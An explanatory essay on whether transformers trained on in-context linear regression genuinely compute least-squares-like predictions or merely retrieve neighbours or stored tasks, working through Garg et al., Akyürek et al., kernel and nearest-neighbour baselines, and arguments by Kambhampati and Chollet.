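# Does near-optimal in-context regression show that transformers do more than look answers up?

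## In-context regression and the claim that models look answers up

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with translation. The prompt pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends with *chien*, and a large language model such as GPT-3 continues with *dog*. The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, so only the examples indicate the task.

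The model may not have learned anything from the two examples. Web text contains the pair *chien* and *dog* many times, so the examples may only narrow down which stored fact to produce. A numerical example is clearer because no fact about the world helps with the answer. Suppose the input (1, 0) goes with the output 2, the input (0, 1) goes with 3, and the prompt ends on the input (2, 1). If the hidden rule multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds the results, the weights must be 2 and 3, and the answer is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7.

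*Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) draws a similar contrast with number pairs. Given only the pairs, a model has to work out how the outputs depend on the inputs. If the prompt adds that the pairs are years and the population of the Earth, the model can use what it has already learned about population growth, including the levelling off at around 8 to 10 billion.

Researchers train small transformers (the neural-network design behind large language models) from scratch on synthetic regression problems, where the task is to predict a number from other numbers. This way, they know exactly what the training data contained and can calculate the best achievable answer. Garg and colleagues' network comes close to that answer, which raises the question of what kind of computation could get it that close.

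### The regression task

To build a prompt, Garg and colleagues draw a weight vector $w$ with $d = 20$ entries from a standard Gaussian distribution (independent entries, mean 0, variance 1). They draw the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and a final input, the query $x_q$, from the same distribution. Then they compute each output as $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The network receives the $k$ input-output pairs and the query, but not $w$, and has to output a number close to $w \cdot x_q$. Each weight vector defines one task, and every training prompt uses a new one.

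Training minimises squared error, and it does so at every position in the prompt, so that one prompt gives practice at predicting from no examples, from one, from two and so on. If $P^i$ stands for the first $i$ pairs followed by the next input, and $M_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big(M_\theta(P^i) - y_{i+1}\big)^2\right].$$

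The network has 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and its layout is that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It trains for 500,000 steps on 64 prompts per step, each with its own weight vector, for a total of 32 million weight vectors. It never processes text. To test the network, the researchers freeze its parameters and give it prompts with new weight vectors. They divide the squared error by $d$, so a model that always outputs 0 scores 1 on average.

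Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, use a noisy version of the task from earlier work by Raventós and colleagues. Each output becomes $y_i = w \cdot x_i + \eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The tasks in the training prompts come from a fixed pool of $T$ weight vectors, which recur with new inputs. $T$ is called the task diversity. A network could memorise a small pool, and testing it on a weight vector outside the pool can show whether it has done so.

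### Rules for predicting the query's output

Several standard rules turn a prompt into a prediction, and they give different predictions on the small example above. Here $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the $k$ inputs, and $y$ is the list of their outputs.

**Least squares** chooses the weights that minimise the summed squared error on the examples and applies them to the query:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{k} (y_i - v \cdot x_i)^2, \qquad \text{prediction} = \hat w \cdot x_q.$$

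When $X^\top X$ has an inverse, the least-squares solution is $\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. In the small example, this gives the weights (2, 3) and the prediction 7. If several weight vectors fit equally well, the convention is to take the one with the smallest norm. In the noiseless task with random inputs, $d$ examples determine $w$ completely. With $k < d$ examples, least squares recovers the part of $w$ that lies in the directions the examples cover and sets the rest to zero. The average normalised error is then $1 - k/d$, which is 0.5 for ten examples in twenty dimensions. No rule can achieve a lower average error, because the prompt contains no information about the missing directions.

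**Ridge regression** adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the estimate in the usual form,

$$\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which helps when the outputs are noisy and a perfect fit would chase the noise. Without noise it only does damage. In the small example a penalty of 1 halves both weights, and the prediction drops from 7 to 3.5.

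**Nearest-neighbour prediction** fits no weights at all. It finds the $m$ examples whose inputs lie closest to the query, a set $N_m(x_q)$, and averages their outputs:

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in N_m(x_q)} y_i.$$

The closest input to (2, 1) is (1, 0), so with $m = 1$ the prediction is 2. With $m = 2$, the prediction is 2.5.

**Kernel regression** replaces the hard choice of neighbours with graded similarity. A kernel $K(x, x')$ is a function that scores how alike two inputs are. The simplest version, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, is a weighted average:

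$$\text{prediction} = \frac{\sum_i K(x_q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x_q, x_i)}.$$

With the common Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$, the small example gives about 2.27. Any other positive kernel would also give a number between 2 and 3, because an average always lies within the range of the values averaged, so none can give the correct answer, 7.

The fuller version, which Turnbull and Simon use, is

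$$\text{prediction} = k_q^\top (K + \delta I)^{-1} y,$$

where $k_q$ lists the similarities between the query and each example, $K$ is the table of similarities among the examples, and $\delta$ is a penalty like the one in ridge regression. The inverse corrects for examples that duplicate one another. It also frees the weights, which may now be negative or larger than 1. If the kernel is the plain product $x \cdot x'$, this formula is ridge regression with $\lambda = \delta$, and as $\delta$ shrinks to zero it becomes least squares. In the small example the weights on the two outputs come to 2 and 1, and $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 7$.

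So the least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt. If every such sum counts as retrieval, the lookup claim is also true of ordinary statistical methods and is not very informative. A more informative version has to restrict the weights, for example by requiring that the prediction copy or average the answers of similar items.

**The Bayes-optimal predictor** is the average answer, given the prompt, under a stated distribution of tasks:

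$$f^*(P) = \mathbb{E}[\,w \cdot x_q \mid P\,] = \int (w \cdot x_q)\; p(w \mid P)\, dw.$$

Here $p(w \mid P)$ is the probability of each weight vector given the examples. For any other prediction $a$, the expected squared error is $(a - f^*(P))^2$ plus a term that does not depend on $a$, so $f^*$ has the lowest possible expected squared error. With Gaussian weights of variance 1 and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, $f^*$ is ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$, which becomes least squares when there is no noise.

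Whether a predictor is optimal depends on the distribution of tasks. Suppose the training pool holds only $T$ weight vectors. The Bayes-optimal predictor for that pool, the stored-task predictor (dMMSE in the literature), treats every prompt as coming from one of those $T$ tasks and averages the stored weight vectors according to how well each fits the examples. Ridge regression is optimal for a different population of tasks, and the two predictors can disagree sharply on a weight vector from outside the pool. Turnbull and Simon call generalisation in this setting "rather paradoxical", since a network that fully optimised its training objective would always treat a new task as one of the old ones.

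### What Kambhampati and Chollet claim

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and François Chollet, the creator of the Keras deep-learning library, have argued that language models mostly retrieve, though they mean slightly different things by this. Neither was writing about small networks trained on regression.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". On his account, a model reconstructs a probable continuation word by word, as an n-gram model does (a model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding ones), whereas a database indexes its records and returns them exactly. The language model is therefore not guaranteed to reproduce anything it has memorised, and it can produce text that nobody wrote. He denies that this amounts to principled reasoning,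 by which he means a procedure that can establish its own answer as correct. He tests for retrieval in planning problems by disguising the names of the objects and actions, which leaves the problem intact but makes retrieval harder. GPT-4 did far worse on the disguised problems.

He concedes that the models are excellent at generating ideas, and that an outside program can check those ideas and keep the sound ones. He also grants that it is hard to tell whether a system, or a person, is remembering a solution or working one out, and that this gets harder as the bank of past questions grows. A year later, in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) discussed models that write out long intermediate text before answering. They called these models clearly better at planning problems and described their training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval", because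 a checker picks out the correct solutions and further training makes the model more likely to produce such solutions directly. They left open whether the new models go beyond approximate retrieval.

"Approximate retrieval" is too vague to predict a specific number for a regression problem. It does not specify which stored items count as similar or how to combine them. A claim that allows unlimited mixing and matching could fit almost any output, so it cannot be tested until someone specifies a rule for selecting and combining the items.

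In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet (2023) compares a language model to a database that holds programs as well as facts. He uses "program" to mean a learned function that maps points in the model's internal space to other points. Part of the prompt acts as a key that selects a program, and the rest supplies its inputs. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite in the style of" is the key, while the poem and the name Shakespeare are the inputs. The database is continuous, so a prompt can land between stored programs and retrieve a blend of them. Chollet allows that one can retrieve more than was put in, and that interpolation can lead to generalisation as well as to error. He presents this as one of several mental models worth keeping.

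The forum post *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* reproduces a statement in which Chollet uses the equation $ax + b = c$ as an example. One pupil might memorise the answers to particular equations, such as $3x + 5 = 2$, while another memorises the method and plugs in new values. Chollet counts both as memorisation, the second of a higher order. He reserves the word "reasoning", in the sense he cares about, for building a new method out of known parts, and he held that language models on their own could not do this. In his view, interpolating between stored programs gave them only "local generalization".

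Chollet applied the same view to in-context learning in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He argued that a frozen model learns nothing on the fly when it only receives a prompt. Patel objected that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. Chollet replied that the model had presumably found a suitable template in its vast training data and reused it. That reply is hard to refute because nobody in the conversation could identify the template. He granted that interpolation can be creative and that people rely on it too.

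Chollet later accepted, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, adapts to tasks it has never seen, though he kept the "memorize, fetch, apply" picture for earlier language models. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit reasoning systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some capacity to handle novelty, but maintain that their performance still depends on how well the training data covers the domain. The strong form of the claim therefore concerns models that answer directly, in one pass per output, as the regression networks do.

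### Three things a regression network could look up

In regression, "lookup" could mean retrieving examples from the prompt, tasks stored during training, or whole training prompts. Each meaning implies a different prediction for a prompt with a new weight vector.

**Lookup among the prompt's own examples** means nearest-neighbour prediction or a kernel-weighted average. It uses no memory of past tasks, so its error should not depend on whether $w$ is new. The error depends on how close the query lies to the examples, and in twenty dimensions it rarely lies close to any. The squared distance between two random inputs averages 40, twice the average squared distance from an input to the origin. The error should therefore fall slowly as examples accumulate, with no sharp drop at the twentieth, where least squares becomes exact. Doubling the query's length should also reveal this kind of lookup,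 because the correct answer doubles but an average stays within the range of the outputs in the prompt.

**Lookup among stored tasks** means that the network has kept weight vectors from training and uses the examples to pick one or blend a few. On a task from the training pool, this can beat ridge regression, because a few examples may be enough to identify one of the $T$ candidates. On a new $w$, the error depends on which vectors are stored. If the network settles on a stored vector $w'$, its average normalised error is $\|w - w'\|^2/d$, and more examples cannot reduce the error below that of the closest stored vector. A vector picked at random would have an average error of 2, twice that of always guessing zero. A network that works this way should therefore do worse on new tasks than on training tasks. The gap should narrow as the pool grows, because an average over enough random weight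 vectors approximates the integral in the Bayes-optimal formula, and the stored-task predictor then approaches ridge regression. Task recall and ridge regression are therefore easiest to tell apart when the pool is small.

**Lookup among whole stored prompts** treats each training prompt as one long list of numbers with an answer attached. Forty examples in twenty dimensions, plus a query, make a list of 860 numbers. If the network copies or averages the answers of the most similar lists, it should fail on a new $w$. It should fail almost as badly on an old $w$ with fresh inputs, where a network that recalls tasks should succeed, because two prompts from the same task look nothing alike as lists. Reordering the examples should also change its prediction, although it doesn't change the least-squares prediction.

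The forecast changes if the network runs the fuller form of kernel regression over stored prompts, because the weights it gives those prompts need not amount to copying. One of Garg and colleagues' cruder baselines estimates $w$ by averaging the products $y_i x_i$, and its prediction is a simple polynomial in the prompt's numbers. A kernel method that fits such polynomials to its stored prompts could find a formula that works for any $w$, including one absent from those prompts. Whether interpolation over training prompts fails on new tasks therefore depends on the kernel and the amount of data.

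Chollet's programs can be read in two ways here. If each stored program is a particular linear function, with its own $w$ built in, his view is a version of task recall, and local generalisation means good predictions only near the stored weight vectors. His example in the interview with Patel suggests this reading. He said that language models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, for common shifts such as three or five but not for nine, and took this to show that they had memorised specific cases. He argued that a model with the general algorithm would handle any shift. But the stored program might also be the regression procedure itself, which takes the examples as inputs, just as the memorised method for $ax + b = c$ takes $a$, $b$ and $c$. A new $w$ would then pose no difficulty, and Chollet would still count a network that matched least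 squares perfectly as having fetched a template.

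## Nearest-neighbour search among the examples in the prompt

Garg and colleagues compared their network with nearest-neighbour prediction partly because it might be easier to build into a transformer than least squares. Each transformer layer contains an operation called attention, which scores the earlier positions in the prompt for the current position, converts the scores into weights, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. If the scores measure how close two inputs are, and the information consists of outputs, attention performs a soft version of nearest-neighbour prediction in a single step. Least squares is harder because it requires inverting a matrix or doing something equivalent.

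### The error curves

The researchers ran the network on 1,280 random prompts and plotted its normalised error against the number of examples. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples. The network's error falls at a similar rate, to 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. Averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples does far worse. Garg and colleagues concluded that the network encodes a more complex algorithm than their simple baselines. (They argue separately that it does not recall stored weight vectors or whole training prompts.)

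A search for neighbours could not produce so steep a fall, because the inputs lie too far apart. Suppose a rule copies the output of the nearest example, $x_n$. Its error is

$$w \cdot x_n - w \cdot x_q = w \cdot (x_n - x_q).$$

The entries of $w$ are independent with variance 1, and the choice of neighbour does not depend on $w$. The average squared error is therefore the squared distance $\|x_n - x_q\|^2$, and dividing by 20 gives the normalised error.

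The squared distance from a query of typical length to a random example averages 40, with a standard deviation of about 11, so even the closest of 40 examples is about 20 squared units away. Copying that example's output scores about 1, which is no better than ignoring the prompt and answering 0. Averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples partly cancels their errors, but it lowers the score only to roughly two thirds.

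More examples would bring the neighbours closer, but extremely slowly. To match the network's error of 0.0006, the nearest example would have to lie within a squared distance of 0.012, which would take on the order of $10^{33}$ examples. The comparison is informative because the problem has twenty dimensions. In one or two dimensions, 40 examples would cover most of the space, and copying a neighbour would often work well.

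### From a small error to a small distance

Two rules can have the same average error and still give different answers. At 40 examples, always guessing 0 and copying the nearest example's output both have an average error of about 1, yet their predictions typically differ by about 4. Matching error curves therefore don't generally show that two rules agree, but they do when the error is close to the lowest possible.

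To see why, write $f$ for the network's prediction on a prompt, $f^*$ for the Bayes-optimal prediction, and $y$ for the correct answer. Splitting the error into two parts and squaring gives

$$(f-y)^2 = (f-f^*)^2 + 2(f-f^*)(f^*-y) + (f^*-y)^2.$$

Now hold the prompt fixed and average over the answers that are still possible. The predictions $f$ and $f^*$ depend only on the prompt, so they stay constant. By definition, $f^*$ is the average of $y$ given the prompt, so $f^* - y$ averages to zero and the middle term disappears. Averaging over prompts as well leaves

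$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2 - \mathbb{E}(f^*-y)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f-f^*)^2.$$

The network's excess error over the Bayes-optimal predictor is exactly its mean squared distance from that predictor. The textbook chapter *Regression* (Shalizi, 2016) derives this result for squared error in general.

With 40 noiseless examples, the Bayes-optimal predictor is exactly right, so all of the network's error is excess. A normalised error of 0.0006 is a mean squared distance of $0.0006 \times 20 = 0.012$, whose square root is about 0.11. The correct answers have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, so the typical gap is about 2.4% of the typical size of an answer. At 20 examples the gap is larger, about 0.63, because 20 random inputs often barely cover some direction in the space, which magnifies small inaccuracies in the calculation.

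The network's closeness to one predictor limits how close it can be to any other. Measure the distance between two rules by the root mean square of the difference between their predictions. By the triangle inequality, for any other rule $g$,

$$\text{distance}(f, g) \;\ge\; \text{distance}(g, f^*) - \text{distance}(f, f^*).$$

The three-neighbour rule has an error of about two thirds and is about 3.7 from the optimum, while the network is 0.11 from the optimum. Their predictions must therefore differ by at least about 3.5 on average, so the network cannot be a three-neighbour rule with a few small corrections.

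At 40 examples, this result is weaker than it may seem, because the prompt determines the answer and all accurate methods agree, whatever their design. Prompts with fewer than 20 examples are more informative. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the examples perfectly, and least squares chooses the smallest, which leads to a particular set of errors. A network that stays near the least-squares curve has to make nearly the same errors. However, subtracting one noisy average from another gives an imprecise estimate of a small distance when both averages are around 0.5.

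In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless regression problems in eight dimensions. They gave the same prompts to the network and to several standard rules, and averaged the squared difference between their predictions. For almost any number of examples, the normalised difference between the network and least squares was below 0.01, so their predictions typically differed by less than a tenth of the answers' standard deviation. The network agreed considerably less well with two nearest-neighbour rules, one that averaged the outputs of the three closest examples equally and one that gave more weight to the closer ones.

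They also measured agreement in a way that does not depend on individual queries. For a given set of examples, they collected the network's predictions on many new inputs and fitted a linear function to them. Its weights were again close to the least-squares weights. With fewer than eight examples, when many solutions fit, the network's predictions consistently matched the smallest one.

All these figures are averages over a particular distribution of prompts. The mean squared distance would also be 0.012 if the network were exactly right on 999 prompts in 1,000 and wrong by about 3.5 on the other one. The derivation places no limit on errors for prompts that the test distribution never or almost never produces.

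The derivation also does not identify the computation the network performs. A program that inverts a matrix, a program that improves a guess in small steps, and an impossibly large table of prompts and answers can all return the same number. Akyürek and colleagues make this distinction, and describe their comparison as a measure of agreement between outputs, whatever algorithm produced them. The error curves rule out nearest-neighbour prediction as a description of the network's outputs on ordinary prompts, but some part of the network may still search for neighbours while computing those outputs.

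### Tests that move the query

Garg and colleagues also built prompts on which neighbour search and least squares should come apart. (They skewed and rescaled the inputs and added noise too, but those tests are less specific to neighbour search.)

One test separated the examples from the query. All the examples shared a randomly chosen sign on each of the 20 coordinates, so they lay in one orthant, the 20-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant. The query was drawn as usual, so it had only about a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the same orthant, and on average its sign differed from the examples' on half of the coordinates. Copying the nearest example's output would now give an error of roughly 1.2, worse than guessing 0. The query's position doesn't affect least squares, which remains exact with 20 or more examples.

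The network's error was 0.062 at 20 examples and 0.004 at 40. Garg and colleagues describe the network as unaffected by the mismatch, which slightly overstates the result, since these errors are about three and seven times the ordinary ones. At 40 examples, the typical gap between the prediction and the correct answer rises from 0.11 to about 0.28, but a rule that relied on nearby examples would have been off by more than 4. In harder problems, with 30 or more dimensions, networks that differed only in their random starting point could have quite different errors on this test, although larger networks usually did better.

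Another test used a query identical to one of the example inputs, so the prompt already contained the answer. The network's error was 0.001 at 10 and 20 examples and 0.0005 at 40. On ordinary queries, no method can average an error below 0.5 after 10 examples. The result rules out a method that always blends the outputs of several neighbours, since the other neighbours would add error. It doesn't distinguish least squares from copying the single nearest output, because both give the exact answer here.

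The opposite case is a query at right angles to every example, which is possible with up to 19 examples. The prompt then contains no information about the answer, and the best prediction is 0. Predicting $p$ instead gives an expected squared error of $p^2 + 20$ for a query of average length, so any nonzero prediction raises the normalised error above 1. The nearest example is then the shortest one, and with 19 examples, copying its output would give a normalised error of about 1.5. The network's error was close to 1, so its predictions must have been close to 0. This was true even of a three-layer network with 0.2 million parameters.

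They also held the examples fixed and moved the query along a straight line through the origin. The correct answer changes in proportion to the query's distance from the origin. A one-neighbour rule's output would stay constant, jump whenever a different example became the closest, and eventually stop changing. For queries of roughly ordinary length, the network's predictions matched the correct answer, or the least-squares estimate when there were too few examples to determine it. The error increased little when the query's length was doubled or divided by as much as 16, and grew slowly beyond that range.

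A more local version of this test uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the prediction changes as each coordinate of the query changes. For least squares the gradient is the estimated weight vector $\hat w$ at every query, while for a one-neighbour rule it is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Garg and colleagues computed the network's gradient on 1,280 prompts and compared its direction with that of the true $w$. The two aligned almost perfectly when the prompt had 20 or more examples. With fewer, the gradient aligned with the part of $w$ that can be determined from the examples.

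The gradient result is strong evidence against copying a single neighbour, and somewhat weaker evidence against a smooth average. A Gaussian kernel average has a gradient equal to $Cw$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the example inputs under the kernel's weights. If those weighted inputs were spread evenly in every direction, $Cw$ would point the same way as $w$. But in twenty dimensions the kernel puts most of its weight on a few examples, so the spread is very uneven. Comparing directions also ignores the gradient's length, so it cannot show whether predictions change by the right amount. The straight-line test does check this, and a kernel average would fail it because its predictions cannot keep growing in proportion to the query.

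### Least squares as a weighted sum of outputs

The best defence of the lookup account is to accept all of these results but deny that they are evidence against lookup. If least squares is itself a kind of lookup, a network that matches least squares may still be looking answers up.

The reply has a sound mathematical basis. For one-dimensional inputs with no constant term, the least-squares prediction is

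$$\hat w\, x_q = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i\, x_q}{\sum_j x_j^2}\right) y_i.$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt. An example's weight is positive if its input is on the same side of zero as the query and negative if it is on the opposite side. Shalizi uses this formula to present linear regression as one of a large family of smoothing methods, all of which predict by combining observed outputs.

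Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, extends the point to any number of dimensions and connects it to transformers. When $X^\top X$ has an inverse, the weight on example $i$ is

$$\omega_i = x_q^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i.$$

Goulet Coulombe reads this as a measure of similarity. On his reading, the method first stretches and rotates the input space until the examples' coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread. It then takes the inner product of the transformed query with each transformed example. An example counts for more if it points in the same direction as the query and if both vectors are long. In the vocabulary of attention, the transformed examples are the keys that the query is compared with, and their outputs are the values it retrieves. He calls the method a "similarity-based retrieval process in a transformed space", but does not claim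 that language models perform least squares.

Unlike the weights of a nearest-neighbour rule, the weights in this formula can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the small example, (1, 0) goes with 2 and (0, 1) goes with 3. $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix, so each weight is the inner product of the query with an example input. If the query is (2, 2), both weights are 2 and least squares predicts $2 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 10$, whereas an average of 2 and 3 cannot exceed 3, whichever kernel is used. If the query is (−1, 0), the weights are −1 and 0, and least squares correctly predicts −2, although both outputs in the prompt are positive.

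Goulet Coulombe recognises this difference, noting that an example that points directly away from the query contributes with the opposite sign, "which no nearest-neighbor rule can do". Standard attention can't do this in one step either. Its softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a single step returns a weighted average of what it retrieves. A whole transformer doesn't have this limit, because other parts of the network can change signs and scale, and later layers can subtract the result of one attention step from another.

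Besides allowing negative weights, least squares makes the weight on each example depend on all the other examples. Suppose the prompt contains the input (1, 0) with output 2 twice, then the input (0, 1) with output 3, and the query is still (2, 2). The weights become 1, 1 and 2, and the prediction is still $2 + 2 + 6 = 10$, because the two copies split the weight of 2 that the single example had before. In a kernel average, all three weights are equal, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from (2, 2). The repetition therefore moves the average from 2.5 to about 2.33, even though the extra pair adds no new information.

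The baseline of Garg and colleagues that averages the products $y_i x_i$ makes it possible to measure how much this dependence matters. Its prediction is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (x_i \cdot x_q)\, y_i.$$

The weights can be negative and of any size, but apart from the factor $1/k$, each depends only on the query and a single example. For Gaussian inputs, the expected normalised error is $(d+1)/k$, which is 1.05 at 20 examples and about 0.53 at 40. Multiplying the prediction by the best constant reduces the error at 40 examples to $21/61$, or about 0.34. The network's error is 0.0006. Allowing negative weights improves on the three-neighbour rule, but nearly all the remaining improvement comes from adjusting each weight to the rest of the prompt.

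Whether the adjusted sum counts as "lookup" depends partly on how the word is defined. One argument for the label is that the prediction is a weighted sum of outputs taken from the prompt, with weights that come from comparing the query with the examples. Someone who considers attention a retrieval mechanism can fairly point out that least squares also fits this description.

Comparing the query with the examples gives the right weights only after a transformation that depends on the inverse of $X^\top X$, and this matrix is different for every prompt. Goulet Coulombe makes a related distinction: in trained attention, the measure of similarity is learned across many tasks, whereas least squares computes one for the particular sample. A network that matches least squares on new prompts has to achieve the effect of that inverse each time. This step solves the equations, and describing the process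 as retrieval doesn't explain it.

The wider definition also includes methods that stay accurate far from their examples, and so lack the weakness Chollet describes as "local generalization". Least squares with 20 independent noiseless examples, for instance, is exactly right at any distance from them. Copying or averaging the outputs of similar examples does have that weakness, but the network doesn't show it on these tests.

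### Transformers that do learn neighbour search

A single attention layer can learn nearest-neighbour prediction, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*. If transformers were incapable of it, the failure of the neighbour account would follow from their design, and these results would be less informative.

They considered inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, with labels that carry no information about one another. In the simplest case each label is +1 or −1 at random. The training target is the label of the example nearest to the query. Because the labels follow no pattern, a model cannot do well by fitting a line or any other general rule, and has to find the right example. The model's prediction is

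$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j\, e^{s_j}}{e^{s_q} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the attention score for example $j$, and $s_q$ is the score for the query's own position, which holds the placeholder label 0. This is a weighted mean of the labels, apart from the small share of weight that goes to the placeholder.

The proof depends on the size of the scores. On a sphere, a larger inner product with the query means a smaller distance, so the layer can use $s_j = \xi\, (x_j \cdot x_q)$ for some positive number $\xi$. Suppose two examples have inner products of 0.9 and 0.8 with the query. When $\xi = 10$, the closer one gets about 2.7 times as much weight. When $\xi = 100$, it gets about 22,000 times as much, so the average in effect copies the closer one. Li and colleagues showed that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, pushes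 the layer towards copying the nearest example in this way. The error goes to zero even though the training problem is non-convex, so gradient descent could in general get stuck.

The trained layer also acts like a nearest-neighbour rule on new kinds of data, as long as the inputs still lie on the sphere and the labels stay within fixed bounds. The inputs can cluster, and the labels can depend on them. The guarantee weakens when an example with a different label is almost as close as the nearest one.

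The theorem proves that attention can learn to copy from the nearest example under restrictive conditions. Training starts from a specially chosen point, with a strong penalty that keeps the layer from attending to the query's own empty label. One of the usual weight matrices stays fixed throughout, and the model has no transformer components other than attention. The theorem does not cover a 12-layer network trained on linear functions.

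Searching for several neighbours is harder for one layer. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, studied a majority vote among the $K$ closest examples, again with labels of +1 and −1. For odd $K$ of at least 3 and at most two fewer than the number of examples, they proved that a one-layer transformer that answers directly will get some prompts wrong, whatever its weights, even if the distances to the examples are clearly separated. Softmax is well suited to singling out the closest example, but much less so to picking out the second and third as well. The same layer can solve the problem if it produces $K-1$ intermediate results before answering, selecting one neighbour at a time and masking those already used. The impossibility result does not apply to the twelve-layer network of Garg and colleagues, but it suggests that their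 three-neighbour baseline was a less natural rule for attention than copying from a single neighbour.

Larger transformers learn nearest-neighbour search when it helps with the task they are trained on. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on prompts of 100 labelled points. The first 20 labels were random, and each later point had the same label as the nearest earlier point. The transformer predicted the final label with 100% accuracy, while four kinds of network without standard attention scored between 79% and 91%.

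The same researchers trained transformers on conjunctions, rules that output 1 only when certain bits of the input have the required values. On prompts of 70 points with 28 bits each, a nearest-neighbour rule got 81% of the final labels right, while the transformer again got 100%. So the same kind of network matches neighbour search when the labels come from neighbours and beats it when they come from a logical rule. What the network learns depends on the structure of the training tasks, and training on the linear tasks of Garg and colleagues rewarded methods more accurate than neighbour search.

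Bhattamishra and colleagues also found neighbour search in a model trained on ordinary text. They kept GPT-2's internal weights fixed and trained only new input and output components to handle the labelled points. The model reached near-perfect accuracy on the 80 labels that followed the nearest-neighbour rule, whereas a network of the same size with random internal weights did little better than chance. Some of GPT-2's attention heads, the units within a layer that each run their own attention step, focused on the label of the nearest earlier point. Since the internal weights had not changed, the model must have learned most of this ability from text.

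A network whose final predictions match least squares could also contain attention heads like these. It might retrieve a few nearby examples in an early layer and correct the result later. The error curves and query tests would not detect this because they measure only the last layer's output, where the nearest examples have no influence beyond the weight that least squares gives them.

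## Recall of tasks stored during training

To detect recall of stored tasks, researchers have to test a network on weight vectors that were not used in training. Moving the query away from the examples cannot reveal recall, because a weight vector defines a whole linear function. If the network has stored the right one, its prediction stays accurate at any distance.

### The stored-task predictor

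For $T$ equally likely stored vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(T)}$ and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the stored-task predictor turns each vector's summed squared error on the examples, $S_j$, into a probability $p_j$ and averages the vectors with those probabilities:

$$S_j = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(y_i - w^{(j)} \cdot x_i\big)^2, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{-S_j/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{T} e^{-S_l/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{prediction} = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{T} p_j\, w^{(j)}\Big) \cdot x_q.$$

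Suppose the store holds three vectors, (1, 3), (2, 5) and (−1, 0), and the noise variance is 0.25. The first example has input (1, 0), the second has input (0, 1), and the query is (2, 1). The table gives the predictions for a task in the store and for a new one. The last row repeats each example ten times. The outputs happen to contain no noise, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Examples | Stored task (1, 3), correct answer 5: stored-task predictor | Same task: ridge regression | New task (2, 3), correct answer 7: stored-task predictor | Same task: ridge regression |
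|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 | 1.60 | 8.52 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.01 | 5.60 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 4.88 | 5.00 | 6.83 |

On the stored task, one example is nearly enough for the stored-task predictor to identify the weights, while ridge regression still has no information about the second weight. On the new task, ridge regression approaches 7, but the stored-task predictor converges to 5, the answer given by (1, 3), which is the stored vector closest to (2, 3). More examples don't correct this, because each one adds $\|w - w^{(j)}\|^2 + \sigma^2$ to $S_j$ on average. The total therefore grows most slowly for the closest vector, which ends up with almost all the probability.

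### The best of 32 million vectors

Garg and colleagues estimated the lowest error their network could achieve by recall alone. They assumed that, for each new task, it could find the closest of the 32 million weight vectors used in training. To simulate this, they drew 32 million random vectors and 500 new ones, then measured the distance from each new vector to its nearest neighbour among the 32 million. The normalised error averaged 0.216 over 20 repetitions, while the real network's error with 40 examples was below 0.001.

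They then trained a network on prompts that used only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, with new inputs in each prompt. Predicting with the best of those 10,000 vectors would give an error of 0.505, yet this network did almost as well as the one trained on 32 million. A network trained on only 1,000 vectors still predicted clearly better than guessing.

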